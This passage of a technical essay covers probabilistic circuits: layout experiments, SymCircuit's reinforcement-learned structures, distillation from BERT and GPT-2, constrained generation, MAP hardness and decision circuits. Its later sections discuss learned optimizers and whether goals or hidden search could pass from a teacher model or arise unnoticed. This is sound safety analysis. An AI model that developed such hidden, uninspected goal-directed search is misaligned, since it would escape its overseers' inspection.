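Zhao and colleagues tested how much this grouping matters. They generated random sequences of tokens in which half the tokens are copies. In one dataset, each token appears twice in a row, as in A A B B C C. In the other, the second half repeats the first, as in A B C A B C. They trained circuits that were identical except for the order of the variables in the vtree. One order pairs neighboring tokens, and the other pairs each token in the first half with its copy in the second. The scores are average losses in nats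 per token, so lower is better.

| Data | Layout pairing neighbors | Layout pairing distant copies | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighboring copies | 3.16 | 6.28 | 3.02 |
| Distant copies | 6.30 | 3.14 | 3.02 |

A circuit with the right layout nearly matches a Transformer, but one with the wrong layout seems to learn nothing about the copying. In a sequence of 32 tokens with neighboring copies, a model predicts 31 tokens, of which 15 are random and 16 are copies. A model that treats the copies as random should therefore have about 31/15, or 2.07, times the loss of a perfect model. The circuit with the wrong layout has 2.08 times the Transformer's loss.

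More training would not solve this, because no weights would make a circuit of practical size work. In each mismatched case, the first split of the vtree separates all 16 tokens from their copies. As with the ten separated pairs in the section on compilation, the circuit then needs exponentially many products at the top, here at least 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

Random splits are unlikely to solve it either. Only about one in 47,000 ways of dividing 32 tokens into equal halves keeps all 16 pairs together. A RAT-SPN with 40 random splits at the top would have less than a 0.1% chance of including such a split, and many lower splits would have to be suitable too. RAT-SPNs may have avoided the problem on MNIST because recognizing a digit does not require an accurate model of how every pixel depends on the others.

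### Mixing several layouts

One remedy is to include several layouts and learn how to use them during training. Zhao and colleagues built circuits whose root is a sum node over components with different vtrees. They trained these mixtures either from scratch or by first training each component separately. For the real text, they trained each component on the part of the data that best suited its layout. UD-ATIS is a collection of questions about air travel.

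| Data | Best single layout | Components trained first | Mixture from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic mixture of both copying patterns | 6.22 | 5.43 | 6.12 |
| UD-ATIS | 6.975 | 6.779 | 6.755 |
| Penn Treebank | 6.527 | 6.527 | 6.531 |

On the synthetic data, both versions of the mixture have the same architecture, so better weights existed that training from scratch failed to find. Even 5.43 is far from the best possible loss. Averaging the two well-matched circuits from the previous experiment would add at most ln 2 nats per sequence to the loss, or about 0.02 per token, and should give a loss of about 3.2. The components here were probably weaker, or the settings differed, so scores are best compared only within the same row.

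On real text, training the components first brought no clear benefit. Training from scratch did slightly better on UD-ATIS, but by no more than the variation between runs, and all three methods performed almost equally on the Penn Treebank. Sentences may not divide neatly into groups with different layouts, or the circuits may have been too small to show a benefit, with only four or eight nodes for each group of variables. Their loss on the Penn Treebank corresponds to choosing among about 680 equally likely words, so they had learned little that a better layout could have improved.

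Zhao and colleagues also restricted which tokens a Transformer could combine, using fixed trees like those of the circuits. On the synthetic mixture, the loss rose from 3.08 to 3.15 or 3.31, depending on the tree, though the 3.31 varied widely between runs. On the Penn Treebank, it rose from 3.82 to 3.83 or 3.87. They see this as evidence that fixed routing hurts any kind of model, but the effect on real text was small.

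Training weights therefore only partly replaces choosing a structure. It can select among a circuit's existing connections, sometimes discarding nearly all of them, but it can't group variables in ways the circuit doesn't allow, and it may miss good solutions that the circuit does allow. For the relocation argument, this means that training still involves optimization when structure learning is skipped. Most of that optimization then happens through millions of small weight changes, which are also scored by how well the circuit fits stored data.

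Training does not choose the circuit's layout. In these experiments, the layout came from a random generator or from people who knew which variables belonged together. A neural network trained on the same data can also guide the choice.

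## Circuits shaped by a neural network

A neural network can make some of the decisions that LearnSPN makes with greedy tests and a RAT-SPN makes at random. It can produce the circuit's structure, label the training data so that the weights are easier to fit, or generate the training data itself. The finished circuit still answers marginal queries in a single pass, but its training depends on a model that is much harder to inspect than a table of counts.

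### Writing a circuit token by token

SymCircuit, mentioned earlier as a way of sampling structures, uses a Transformer to write them. Ju represents a circuit as a sequence of tokens that starts at the root and completes each branch before beginning the next. There are tokens for a sum node with two or three children, a product node with a given number of children, and a leaf for a given variable. Without its weights, the two-variable circuit from the first section becomes:

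sum-2, product-2, leaf-X, leaf-Y, product-2, leaf-X, leaf-Y

The Transformer generates one token at a time, with probabilities that depend on the earlier tokens. A grammar mask tracks which variables each unfinished node still has to cover, and sets the probability of any illegal token to zero. After "product-2, leaf-X", for example, the mask rules out a second leaf for X, which would make the product non-decomposable. Even an untrained Transformer therefore generates only smooth and decomposable circuits.

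The Transformer is first trained to imitate LearnSPN by predicting the tokens of 60 circuits that LearnSPN produced. It is then trained with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method. The Transformer generates a circuit, a separate algorithm fits the circuit's weights, and the reward is the circuit's average log-likelihood on the training data. An update then makes the choices that produced that circuit more likely if the reward is higher than usual, and less likely if it is lower.

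A circuit for NLTCS, the smallest of the standard datasets, has 50 to 100 tokens but earns only one reward. According to Ju, the grammar and earlier choices largely determine the product and leaf tokens, which leaves only 3 to 6 real decisions, all of them about sum nodes. Updating on every token adds noise from the others. With T tokens and D real decisions, and assuming that every token contributes equal and independent noise, updating only on the decisions improves the ratio of signal to noise by a factor of

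$$\sqrt{T/D}$$

Averaging over n circuits improves that ratio by a factor of √n, so the restricted update should need about T/D times fewer circuits. Ju measured T/D at 15 to 30. In practice, the restricted update did slightly better with 120 circuits than the unrestricted update did with 4,000, about 33 times as many.

The restriction also limits which structures reinforcement learning can find. Reinforcement learning mainly adjusts where the circuit mixes distributions and how many it mixes, so LearnSPN probably determines most of how the circuit groups variables.

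### The policy that training aims for

A policy π gives each structure S a probability π(S) of being written. SymCircuit's training tries to maximize

$$J(\pi)=\sum_S \pi(S)\,R(S)-\alpha\sum_S \pi(S)\ln\frac{\pi(S)}{P_0(S)}$$

Here R(S) is the reward and P₀ is the policy after imitation. The second sum is the KL divergence, which measures how far π has moved from P₀, and α sets how strongly the objective penalizes this change. Without this term, the best policy would always generate the highest-scoring circuit.

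The best policy has a simple formula. Define

$$\pi^*(S)=\frac{P_0(S)\,e^{R(S)/\alpha}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for R(S) and substituting the result into J cancels P₀ and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\alpha\ln Z-\alpha\sum_S \pi(S)\ln\frac{\pi(S)}{\pi^*(S)}$$

The remaining sum is another KL divergence, so it is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*. That makes π* the unique best policy. (Ju gets the same result with a Lagrange multiplier.) Since R(S) is the total log-likelihood divided by the number of records N, the formula becomes

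$$\pi^*(S)\propto P_0(S)\;p(D\mid S)^{1/(N\alpha)}$$

If α = 1/N, the exponent is 1 and the formula looks like Bayes' rule, with a prior multiplied by a likelihood. Ju concludes that the best policy is then the exact posterior distribution over structures.

### Why this is not the exact posterior

Bayes' rule for structures requires the likelihood averaged over all possible weights, as in the Bayesian scores discussed earlier. SymCircuit's reward uses the likelihood with fitted weights, which favors structures with more weights. In the earlier table with counts of 30, 20, 20 and 30, modeling the dependence gained 2.01 nats with fitted weights but only 0.57 with weights averaged under a uniform prior. With equal priors and α = 1/N, the policy's odds for the larger structure would be 7.5 to 1, while the posterior odds are 1.8 to 1.

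The problem grows with the size of the dataset. NLTCS has 16,181 training records, so under BIC the missing penalty is about 4.8 nats per weight. Each superfluous weight would therefore inflate a structure's odds by a factor of about 127.

P₀ is also an unusual prior because it comes from imitating circuits that LearnSPN learned from data. Ju calls it "data-informed". If LearnSPN used the same records, the data are counted twice.

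The experiments used α = 0.01, far above 1/N (about 0.00006), which makes the exponent only 0.006. Suppose one structure fits each record 0.01 nats better than another on average, or 162 nats better over the whole dataset. With equal priors, an exponent of 1 would favor the better-fitting structure by about 10⁷⁰ to 1, but the exponent in the experiments favors it by only 2.7 to 1. Ju acknowledges this and describes the trained policy as a heavily smoothed approximation to the posterior. The missing penalty also hardly matters at this setting, because the factor of 127 per weight shrinks to 1.03.

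The formula correctly gives the optimum of Ju's objective, but no value of α makes that optimum the exact posterior unless the reward changes. The policy should still avoid clearly bad circuits, since a difference of 0.1 nats per record gives odds of 22,000 to 1.

The smoothing affects the uncertainty estimates. When Ju averaged the predictions of ten sampled circuits, differences between structures accounted for 85% of the estimated variance. An exact posterior based on 16,181 records would probably concentrate on a few structures, so much of that 85% may come from the choice of α.

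### Catching up with LearnSPN

| Average test log-likelihood (nats) | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | LearnSPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLTCS, 16 variables | −6.229 | −6.105 | −6.093 |
| Plants, 69 variables | −16.43 | −15.77 | about −12.98 |

On NLTCS, reinforcement learning closed about 90% of the gap to LearnSPN. SymCircuit had started by copying LearnSPN's circuits and did not overtake it, and ID-SPN had already reached a log-likelihood of −6.02 on this dataset in 2014. On Plants, reinforcement learning closed 19% of the gap in 25 epochs. LearnSPN's circuit gives a typical Plants record about 16 times the probability that SymCircuit's does. SymCircuit was still improving on Plants when Ju reported these results, so the final difference may be smaller.

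SymCircuit's potential advantage is that its reward depends on the finished circuit. In the earlier coin-flip example, LearnSPN rejects the first split. SymCircuit's policy could learn to make that split if it happened to generate a circuit with both splits, because the reward would reinforce all the choices that led to that circuit. SymCircuit's training is therefore more goal-directed than LearnSPN's, although Ju's results do not yet show a benefit from this.

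### In what sense the policy is an agent

SymCircuit's policy is an agent in the reinforcement learning sense because it takes actions and receives rewards. Its actions only add tokens to a circuit, and its reward depends only on that circuit and a fixed table of records. Influencing people or future data therefore cannot raise the reward, as long as nobody adds records that earlier circuits helped to produce. The best policy also has a known exact formula, which is rare for an agent, and that formula depends only on the structures, their fit and the starting policy.

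A separate concern is that the Transformer might become a learned optimizer, comparing possible circuits internally before it writes one. SymCircuit offers little opportunity for this. The Transformer receives the tokens written so far but not the data, so it cannot calculate how well a candidate would fit. It can only use what its weights have retained about which choices earned high rewards. That could be little more than a list of preferences, since choosing between two and three children at each of six nodes gives only 64 combinations.

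Ju also trained a value head, an extra output meant to predict the reward from a partly written circuit, but on NLTCS it explained almost none of the variation in rewards. Planning several tokens ahead would require some such prediction, so this failure is weak evidence that the policy does not plan ahead. Internal search would be much more useful to a larger policy that read a new dataset and then wrote a circuit for it.

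### Hidden variables with labels from a deep model

Other methods use a neural network mainly to help learn the weights. Each sum node acts like a hidden variable whose value identifies which child produced a record. The data don't include this value, so EM has to estimate it, and in a large circuit EM often settles on a poor solution. In *Scaling Up Probabilistic Circuits by Latent Variable Distillation*, Liu, Zhang and Van den Broeck (2022) found that circuits soon stopped improving as their number of parameters grew, even though a larger circuit can represent more distributions.

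Their remedy is to get values for the hidden variables from a deep model, which they call the teacher. For a hidden Markov model of Wikipedia text, they used BERT, a Transformer that turns text into embeddings (lists of numbers that reflect meaning). They worked with passages of 32 tokens:

1. At each position, compute BERT's embedding of the text from there to the end of the passage.
2. Sort the embeddings for that position into clusters with k-means, and use each passage's cluster number as its hidden state.
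3. Fit the weights to the text and these labels together, which only requires counting.
4. Remove the labels and continue training on the text alone with EM.

The third step is justified because a sum of probabilities is at least as large as any one of its terms:

$$\ln p(x)=\ln\sum_z p(x,z)\;\ge\;\ln p(x,z')$$

Raising the right-hand side for a labeled value z′ therefore raises a lower limit on the log-likelihood. In the two-variable circuit, the record with X and Y both 1 gets 0.432 from the left branch and 0.024 from the right, for a log-likelihood of −0.79. Labeling the record "left" gives a limit of −0.84, close to the true value, but labeling it "right" gives −3.73, so poor labels can lead training to the wrong weights.

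With random starting weights, the hidden Markov model stopped improving as Liu and colleagues added hidden states, but with BERT's labels it kept improving up to 1,250 states, the largest number they tried.

For images, the hidden variables describe small patches. The labels came from a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct pictures with missing patches. Liu, Liu and colleagues later improved the method in *Understanding the Distillation Process from Deep Generative Models to Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2023) by letting the labels and the circuit develop together. The table gives bits per color value, where lower is better.

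| Images | Best circuit without distillation | Distillation, 2022 | Distillation, 2023 | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | 4.82 | 4.38 | 4.06 | 3.72 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 4.67 | 4.12 | 3.80 | 3.40 |
| CIFAR | 4.61 | 4.37 | 3.87 | 2.65 |

A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the improvement from 4.82 to 4.38 saves about 1,350 bits per image. On these images, a circuit with about 25 million parameters and distillation beat one with about 400 million and no distillation. (The Monarch comparison in the previous section lists 5.08 for the best other circuit on ImageNet, so it probably prepared the images differently, and scores are best compared within each table.)

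The 2023 method also changes the circuit's structure. It starts with all patches in one cluster, then repeatedly fits a circuit for each cluster, moves each patch to the cluster whose circuit gives it the highest probability, selects clusters that fit poorly, and splits them according to the neural features. Each split copies only the nodes with high flow and shares the rest. The network's features and the circuit's likelihood therefore both influence which nodes exist. Growing the circuit this way contributes only part of the gain, since a similar circuit without growing reached 4.12 on the smaller ImageNet images, compared with 4.06 with growing.

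### How a circuit can outscore its teacher

In one experiment, the 2023 teacher was a VQ-VAE, a network that compresses image patches into a limited set of codes and reconstructs the image from them. The teacher scored −2,493 on ImageNet and the circuit it trained scored −2,317, but the two numbers measure different things. The teacher's score is a lower limit on its log-likelihood, because the VQ-VAE cannot add up the probabilities of all possible codes. The circuit's score is exact because the circuit can compute this sum. When Liu and colleagues scored the circuit with the same kind of lower limit, it got −2,499, almost the same as the teacher, so its advantage came from computing the sum exactly rather than from modelling images better.

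What a circuit can learn depends on its own form as well as the teacher's quality, so a less capable teacher can also be more useful. An ordinary VQ-VAE decoder lets neighboring patches influence each other in ways the circuit cannot reproduce. Liu and colleagues replaced it with a decoder that handles each patch separately, which made the teacher worse but improved the student from 4.18 to 4.06 bits.

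*Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (Shao and Liu, 2026) helps explain why labels are useful. If two blocks of variables are independent given a hidden variable with h states, their mutual information is at most log₂ h bits, because all the information they share must pass through that variable. With 2,048 states, circuits trained on ImageNet patches without a teacher could use 11 bits, but they used only 3.62 on average. Each doubling of the number of states had added just 0.23 bits. Shao and Liu estimate that the dependence in the data was at least about 8.4 bits.

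The circuits therefore had room to represent more dependence, and the data contained more, but training did not capture it. Distillation may help because it gives the states different roles from the start. This explanation is plausible, but these measurements do not test it directly because they come from circuits trained without distillation.

### Learning from a language model's own text

A teacher can also supply the training data. In *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) trained a hidden Markov model for their system, GeLaTo, on sentences from GPT2-large, a language model with 774 million parameters. Each of the 40 rounds of EM used 200,000 new sentences. BERT-style labels also helped train the hidden Markov model. It had 4,096 states, which takes about 223 million parameters according to *Norm-Q* (2025), a paper on compressing such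 models.

Maximizing likelihood on these samples makes the circuit imitate the language model, because

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{LM}}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{PC}})=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{LM}}[\ln p_{\mathrm{LM}}(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{LM}}[\ln p_{\mathrm{PC}}(x)]$$

and only the second term depends on the circuit.

The copy is useful for questions that the original cannot answer efficiently. Suppose a sentence must contain the word "frisbee". A language model gives probabilities for the next token, but the chance that "frisbee" appears later depends on every possible continuation, and there are about 10¹⁵⁰ sequences of 32 tokens. A hidden Markov model can compute this chance exactly under its own distribution. GeLaTo multiplies the two:

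$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{text},\text{rule})\;\propto\;p_{\mathrm{LM}}(\text{next}\mid\text{text})\;p_{\mathrm{PC}}(\text{rule}\mid\text{text},\text{next})$$

Suppose the language model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the chance of a later "frisbee" is 1% after the first and 4% after the second. Given that "frisbee" appears later, the second token's probability rises to 0.016 / 0.022, or about 73%.

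Zhang and colleagues tested GeLaTo on CommonGen, where each sentence has to use three to five given concepts. With a GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task, all of GeLaTo's sentences used the required concepts, compared with 97.9% for a version of NeuroLogic, a method that searches ahead while it generates text. GeLaTo scored 34.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with sentences written by people, and NeuroLogic scored 28.2. When GPT-2 had no keyword training, GeLaTo's fastest setting took 14 to 39 seconds per sentence, while NeuroLogic took 473 to 614. NeuroLogic was faster when GPT-2 had that training.

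In GeLaTo, earlier training clearly replaces some of the search at query time. NeuroLogic searches for promising continuations, while GeLaTo's circuit adds up the probabilities of all of them. GeLaTo still uses beam search, which keeps several partial sentences and extends the most promising ones. Its results kept improving as the number of partial sentences rose from 16 to 128.

Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) later widened the range of rules in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*. They allow any rule that can be checked by a finite automaton, a machine that reads tokens in order and tracks only which of a fixed set of states it is in. Their system, Ctrl-G, works backward from the end of the text and stores the chance that the finished text will satisfy the rule for every combination of position, hidden state and automaton state. It also works with a language model of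 7 billion parameters.

A finite automaton cannot track unlimited nesting, such as brackets within brackets, and can need exponentially many states even when the depth is limited. Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026), in *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, avoid this by adding a stack that records unclosed brackets. They show that the same kind of calculation then takes polynomial time for grammars like those of SQL and JSON.

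These guarantees hold even if the circuit otherwise approximates the language model poorly, because a token that makes the rule impossible to satisfy still gets probability zero. The accuracy of the approximation does affect the quality of the text. GeLaTo's BLEU score rose as the circuit's likelihood on GPT-2's sentences improved.

### What the copy misses

A hidden Markov model with 4,096 states can carry at most 12 bits of information from the text so far to the text that follows, by the limit Shao and Liu describe. Zhao and colleagues' argument about fixed mixtures implies that at most 4,096 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens can ever get a probability above 50% from such a model.

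*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the loss with the phrase "they fired the coach after just one". Replacing "coach" with "employee" should make words like "season" and "game" less likely, but it barely changed the hidden Markov model's predictions.

Their solution uses the language model to process the existing text and a small network to convert the model's internal representation into probabilities for the current hidden state. The hidden Markov model then adds up the possible continuations as before. This reduced perplexity by 10% to 15% overall and by 60% for the next token. In a test of steering GPT-2 away from toxic text, it lowered the average toxicity score from 0.254 to 0.015 and made generation only 14% slower. An earlier system, *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), had similarly steered text by meaning,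 using a plain hidden Markov model.

The extra accuracy has a drawback for anyone who chose a circuit to avoid hidden search. The sum over continuations is still exact and easy to check, but a Transformer now computes its starting point for every query, and that Transformer could contain computations that nobody has identified.

### What can pass from teacher to circuit

The experiments show that a circuit can learn useful groupings of data from a teacher, as well as the statistical patterns in the teacher's text. A circuit that fits those patterns well should also copy the teacher's errors and biases, because matching the teacher's samples raises the likelihood whether or not the samples are accurate.

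Whether a teacher's goals could pass to a circuit is conjecture. The experiments measured likelihood, text quality and success at following rules, which would not reveal a goal. A circuit could learn how often a goal-directed teacher behaves in a certain way without acquiring the process that chose the behavior. For example, a circuit trained on a chess program's games might predict its usual openings well. In an unfamiliar position, it would combine patterns from earlier games instead of exploring new moves, unless its sums and products had come to encode such a search.

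Distillation extends the relocation argument by another step, because some of the optimization behind the circuit happened during the teacher's training. The circuit's score still measures only its fit to fixed data, but other objectives can shape that data. If developers trained a language model to please human raters, its text would reflect what those raters rewarded. A circuit fitted to that text would reproduce some of those tendencies, even though no rater saw the circuit's output.

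## Circuits that choose the best option

Marginal and conditional queries compute totals, such as the probability of a disease given two symptoms. But people often want the best of many possibilities, such as the most probable combination of diseases or the treatment with the best expected result. Comparing the possibilities sometimes takes a long search. In other cases, one pass from the leaves to the root is enough to select an action.

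### The best branch and the best answer

The usual method for a MAP query, as in the section on compilation, replaces every sum with a maximum. A downward pass then follows the child that gave the maximum at each of these nodes and reads the answer from the leaves. Poon and Domingos used this method for sum-product networks in general, but París and colleagues explain that it is guaranteed to be correct only for deterministic circuits.

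In the three-cluster example from the section on LearnSPN, taking the maximum returns state a, with probability 0.4, although state b has a total probability of 0.6. This correctly finds the most probable branch, but b's probability is divided between two branches.

Adding a variable H that records the branch makes this circuit deterministic. Taking the maximum then correctly finds the most probable pair, branch 1 with state a. But finding the most probable state alone requires summing out H, which brings back the original circuit and its problem. Determinism therefore makes MAP queries easy only if they include every unobserved variable. Queries that leave some out, called marginal MAP queries, can be hard even for the deterministic circuits that LearnPSDD produces.

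### Why no fast method works for every circuit

Conaty, Mauá and de Campos (2017), in *Approximation Complexity of Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks*, prove that MAP is NP-complete even for a circuit with a single sum node above a layer of products. Their proof encodes a classic hard problem equivalent to finding the largest group of guests in which no two are on bad terms.

Suppose Ben is on bad terms with both Ann and Cal, who like each other. The circuit has one product per guest. Each product invites that guest, excludes anyone on bad terms with them, and gives everyone else a probability of 0.5:

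$$0.4\,(A{:}1)(B{:}0)(C{:}0.5)+0.2\,(A{:}0)(B{:}1)(C{:}0)+0.4\,(A{:}0.5)(B{:}0)(C{:}1)$$

With these weights, each guest in a compatible group adds 0.2 to the group's probability. Inviting Ann and Cal therefore has probability 0.4, while inviting any one guest alone has probability 0.2. The most probable setting is the largest compatible group, so a fast method for MAP would also solve the guest problem. Replacing the sum with a maximum does not help, because all three branches tie with a best value of 0.2.

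Approximation is hard too. In circuits of this shape with n branches, taking the maximum can give a setting up to n times less probable than the best one. No fast method can guarantee a much better factor unless P = NP.

With one more layer, the guarantees become far weaker. A circuit can encode a logical formula with 100 clauses so that the circuit's highest probability is at least 1% lower when no assignment satisfies every clause than when one does. Multiplying 1,000 independent copies of the circuit increases that gap to a factor of about 23,000, so even a very rough approximation of the highest probability would show whether the formula can be satisfied.

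### Searching when the query arrives

These are worst cases, and many real queries are easier. *Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* (Mei, Jiang and Tu, 2017) presents an exact solver that uses fast marginals to shorten the search. The solver fixes one variable at a time and keeps the best complete setting found so far. Before exploring a partial setting, it computes the total probability of all its completions. If that total is 0.01 and the best setting so far has probability 0.02, no completion can be more probable than the best setting, so the solver skips them all.

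Mei and colleagues tested the solver on LearnSPN circuits for the 20 standard datasets, with 1,000 queries per dataset and a limit of ten minutes per query. In each query, 30% of the variables were the ones to solve for, another 30% were fixed and the rest were summed out. The solver finished every query on six datasets, including Accidents. It finished only 340 on Netflix, which has slightly fewer variables than Accidents, and none on eight other datasets.

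The table compares several methods on the Netflix queries. The last column counts how often each one matched the best answer that any method found.

| Method | Average time (seconds) | Best answer, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum at every sum node | 0.002 | 425 |
| 100 best branches | 1.0 | 802 |
| Argmax-product | 3.6 | 906 |
| Exact search, stopped after ten minutes | 499 | 933 |

The second method finds the 100 highest-scoring branches and evaluates their settings in the full circuit. Argmax-product, which Conaty and colleagues introduced, takes the best candidate from each child of a sum node and scores each one on the whole sum. In the three-cluster example, it would compare 0.4 for a with 0.6 for b and return b. Here more computation produced better answers, whereas a marginal query is exact after one pass.

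A newer solver, from *Probably Approximately Correct Maximum A Posteriori Inference* (Shorvon, Mallmann-Trenn and Watson, 2026), draws random settings from the circuit and adds up the probabilities of the different settings drawn so far. If the best of them is at least as probable as all the undrawn settings combined, it must be the answer. In the three-cluster example, drawing b once is enough, because b has probability 0.6 and all the other settings together have 0.4.

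Otherwise, the solver stops when it has enough samples for a statistical guarantee. If the best setting so far has a probability of 0.001, about 2,700 samples give 95% confidence that this is within 10% of the highest possible probability. If its probability is one in a billion, the same guarantee needs about 2.7 billion samples, so the method works well only if a few settings hold much of the probability.

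### Adding decisions and utilities

*Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making* (2012) points out that marginal MAP can be treated as a "blind decision problem", in which someone must choose before observing anything. *Sum-Product-Max Networks for Tractable Decision Making* (Melibari, Poupart and Doshi, 2016) builds decisions into the circuit. A max node represents a decision and has one child for each option. Utility leaves hold numbers for how good each outcome is.

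Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3. Taking an umbrella is worth 70 in rain and 80 in dry weather, while leaving it at home is worth 0 and 100. Each option has a sum node that averages its utilities, and the max node compares the results:

$$\max(0.3\times70+0.7\times80,\;\;0.3\times0+0.7\times100)=\max(77,70)=77$$

One upward pass gives the highest expected utility, and following the winning edge gives the decision, "take it".

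The order of the nodes encodes what the person knows when choosing. Someone who can look outside first needs a circuit with the sum above the maxima:

$$0.3\times\max(70,0)+0.7\times\max(80,100)=91$$

Both circuits are valid under Melibari and colleagues' definition, which requires smoothness, decomposability, the same scope for all children of a max node, and no decision appearing twice on any path from root to leaf. One pass through a valid circuit computes the maximum expected utility exactly, but only for the order of observations and decisions that the circuit's structure represents.

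### Learning from past decisions

LearnSPMN, by Melibari and colleagues, extends LearnSPN. It learns from data on what people observed, what they decided and how well things turned out. The user specifies the order of observations and decisions. When the next item in that order is a decision, the algorithm splits the rows by the option chosen and creates a max node. Otherwise it splits columns and rows as LearnSPN does.

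Splitting rows by past decisions can be misleading. Suppose it rained on 30 of 100 days, and people took umbrellas on 27 of the rainy days and 13 of the dry ones. Rain then fell on 67.5% of the days with an umbrella but only 5% of the days without. A circuit learned from these two groups would assign a value of about 73 to taking the umbrella and 95 to leaving it, so it would return "leave it". The true values are still 77 and 70, because carrying an umbrella does not cause rain. Fitting the same table more accurately would not fix this, but including the forecast as an earlier observation would, if the forecast explains people's choices.

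Melibari and colleagues tested LearnSPMN on ten datasets simulated from known decision models, including models of HIV screening, computer repair and lung cancer staging. The learned decisions were optimal on seven datasets and differed from the optimal ones in 5% to 10% of cases on the other three. On the dataset about air pollution from a power plant, only 5.4% of decisions differed, but this lowered expected utility from 0.748 to 0.628 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of decisions that are optimal can therefore be a poor guide to how much the mistakes reduce expected utility.

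Learning the circuits took 1 to 202 seconds, and they then found the best decision 3 to 77 times faster than the original models did. Here, work done in training replaced an optimization over actions, which is much closer to the argument that search moves from inference into training than replacing Gibbs sampling was.

### Planning over several steps

*Recurrent Sum-Product-Max Networks for Decision Making in Perfectly-Observed Environments* (Tatavarti, Doshi and Hayes, 2020) extends these circuits to sequences of decisions. The method learns a template for one time step and links copies of it. Each upward pass through the template works like a Bellman update, a standard planning step that computes how good a situation is from the values of the situations that can follow it.

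They learned from records of an agent acting at random, which avoids the umbrella problem. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the resulting policy earned an average reward of 0.8, matching the optimum. A reinforcement learning method trained on the same records earned 0.3. The template and the part above it had 419 nodes in total, compared with over a million for a circuit that LearnSPMN built for all eight steps at once.

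Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Tractable Inference Perspective of Offline RL*, combine a circuit with a separate search. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent must learn to act well from recorded episodes, without trying anything new. Their system, Trifle, uses a sequence model to suggest actions and a circuit to estimate the chance that each will lead to a high total reward:

$$p(\text{action}\mid\text{state},\text{high reward})\;\propto\;p_{\text{model}}(\text{action}\mid\text{state})\;p_{\text{PC}}(\text{high reward}\mid\text{state},\text{action})$$

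This has the same form as GeLaTo's formula for making a sentence contain "frisbee", with a high reward in place of the required word. An action with a low probability under the model can therefore become likely if it has a much better chance than other actions of earning a high reward.

The action more likely to earn a high reward can have the lower average reward. If "high" means at least 60, an action that gives 100 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise is more likely to earn a high reward than one that always gives 50, but its average is only 10. Liu and colleagues prove that sampling actions whose expected reward exceeds a threshold is NP-hard, even for a very simple circuit. Trifle therefore samples with the formula, then rejects candidates whose expected reward is too low.

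A beam search, like the one in GeLaTo, then extends several partial plans with new candidate actions, uses the circuit to compute their expected rewards, and keeps the best. After a fixed number of steps, the agent takes the first action of the best plan. The circuit can sum over all the situations that might arise during a plan, whereas other sequence models have to sample them.

On nine tasks with simulated walking robots, Trifle raised the average score of one such model, the Trajectory Transformer, from 78.9 to 83.1, where 100 is the score of a well-trained agent. The best other method averaged 81.8. Trifle also did better in a taxi game in which 30% of moves could go astray, where exact sums over possible outcomes should help most. When the force at the robots' feet was limited, Trifle scored 109.6 against 100.0 on one task, but 105.1 against 103.6 on another, a difference within the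 variation between runs.

### Why counting passes is not enough

Mei and colleagues' solver may make thousands of passes through a circuit to find the most probable combination of diseases. This is search, but its result only describes the patient, and nothing in the program favors one state of health over another. The umbrella circuit makes one upward pass and chooses an action for what it is expected to achieve. It meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, although it compares only two actions.

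The number of passes can depend on how the program is written. An eight-step plan takes eight passes through Tatavarti and colleagues' template, or one pass through a circuit containing eight linked copies of it. A rule that accepted only single-pass systems would reject the first program and accept the second, although both do the same calculation and choose the same actions.

A system that maximizes probability gives a prediction, while one that maximizes expected utility gives a recommendation, which becomes an action if a machine carries it out. The distinction can be less clear when the variables include actions. Computing an expert's most probable action with a circuit imitates that expert. Computing the most probable action given a high reward favors actions associated with high reward, even if the circuit was trained only to fit recorded episodes.

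This complicates the relocation argument, which would lead us to look for goal-directed search in training or in the trained circuit. In Trifle, the training score measures only how well the circuit fits the data. The goal enters through the query for high reward and the beam search that compares plans.

### Search that a designer can see

One reply is that all of this search is open to inspection. Each max node is labeled with its decision, the utility leaves hold readable numbers, and a designer chose which columns of the data count as decisions and utilities. In the umbrella circuit, raising the value of staying dry without an umbrella from 100 to 115 reverses the recommendation, because leaving the umbrella behind is then worth 80.5. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building in search by hand could also reduce the need for a trained model to develop its own.

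This is an advantage over a neural network in which nobody knows whether a comparison takes place. But it covers only the nodes that a designer labeled, and a goal that is easy to see can still be a bad one. A hospital that used early discharge as its utility would get a circuit that is easy to read but sends patients home too soon. The circuit that learned from umbrella habits would also look fine on inspection, with correct utilities and a clearly labeled decision, because its error is in the estimated chances of rain.

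The maximization may also happen outside the circuit. Peharz notes that decision theory defines the best decision using only a probability distribution and a measure of loss. A short program could therefore use an ordinary circuit to compute the chance of rain, calculate 77 and 70, and pick the larger. Inspecting the circuit would reveal no max node, even though the complete system would choose the same actions as before. In Trifle, the beam search is ordinary, readable code, but the candidates it compares come partly from a neural network. Checking such a system for goals therefore means examining the queries, the surrounding program and the source of the candidates, as well as the circuit.

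## Whether a search over circuits can select one that itself searches

The previous section described max nodes and beam searches that designers added on purpose. Training might also produce a model that searches without anyone intending it. A learning algorithm keeps whatever scores well, and on some tasks a model that searches for its answers scores better than one that follows fixed rules. If this happened in a probabilistic circuit, some of the search that had been moved into training would return at query time, in a part of the circuit that nobody had labeled as a search.

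### When training favors a model that searches

Under the toy formula from the first section, one condition for selecting a circuit that searches is that the task comes in many varieties. Hubinger and colleagues contrast tic-tac-toe, which a program can play perfectly by following simple rules, with Go and chess, where the best programs of the time searched explicitly.

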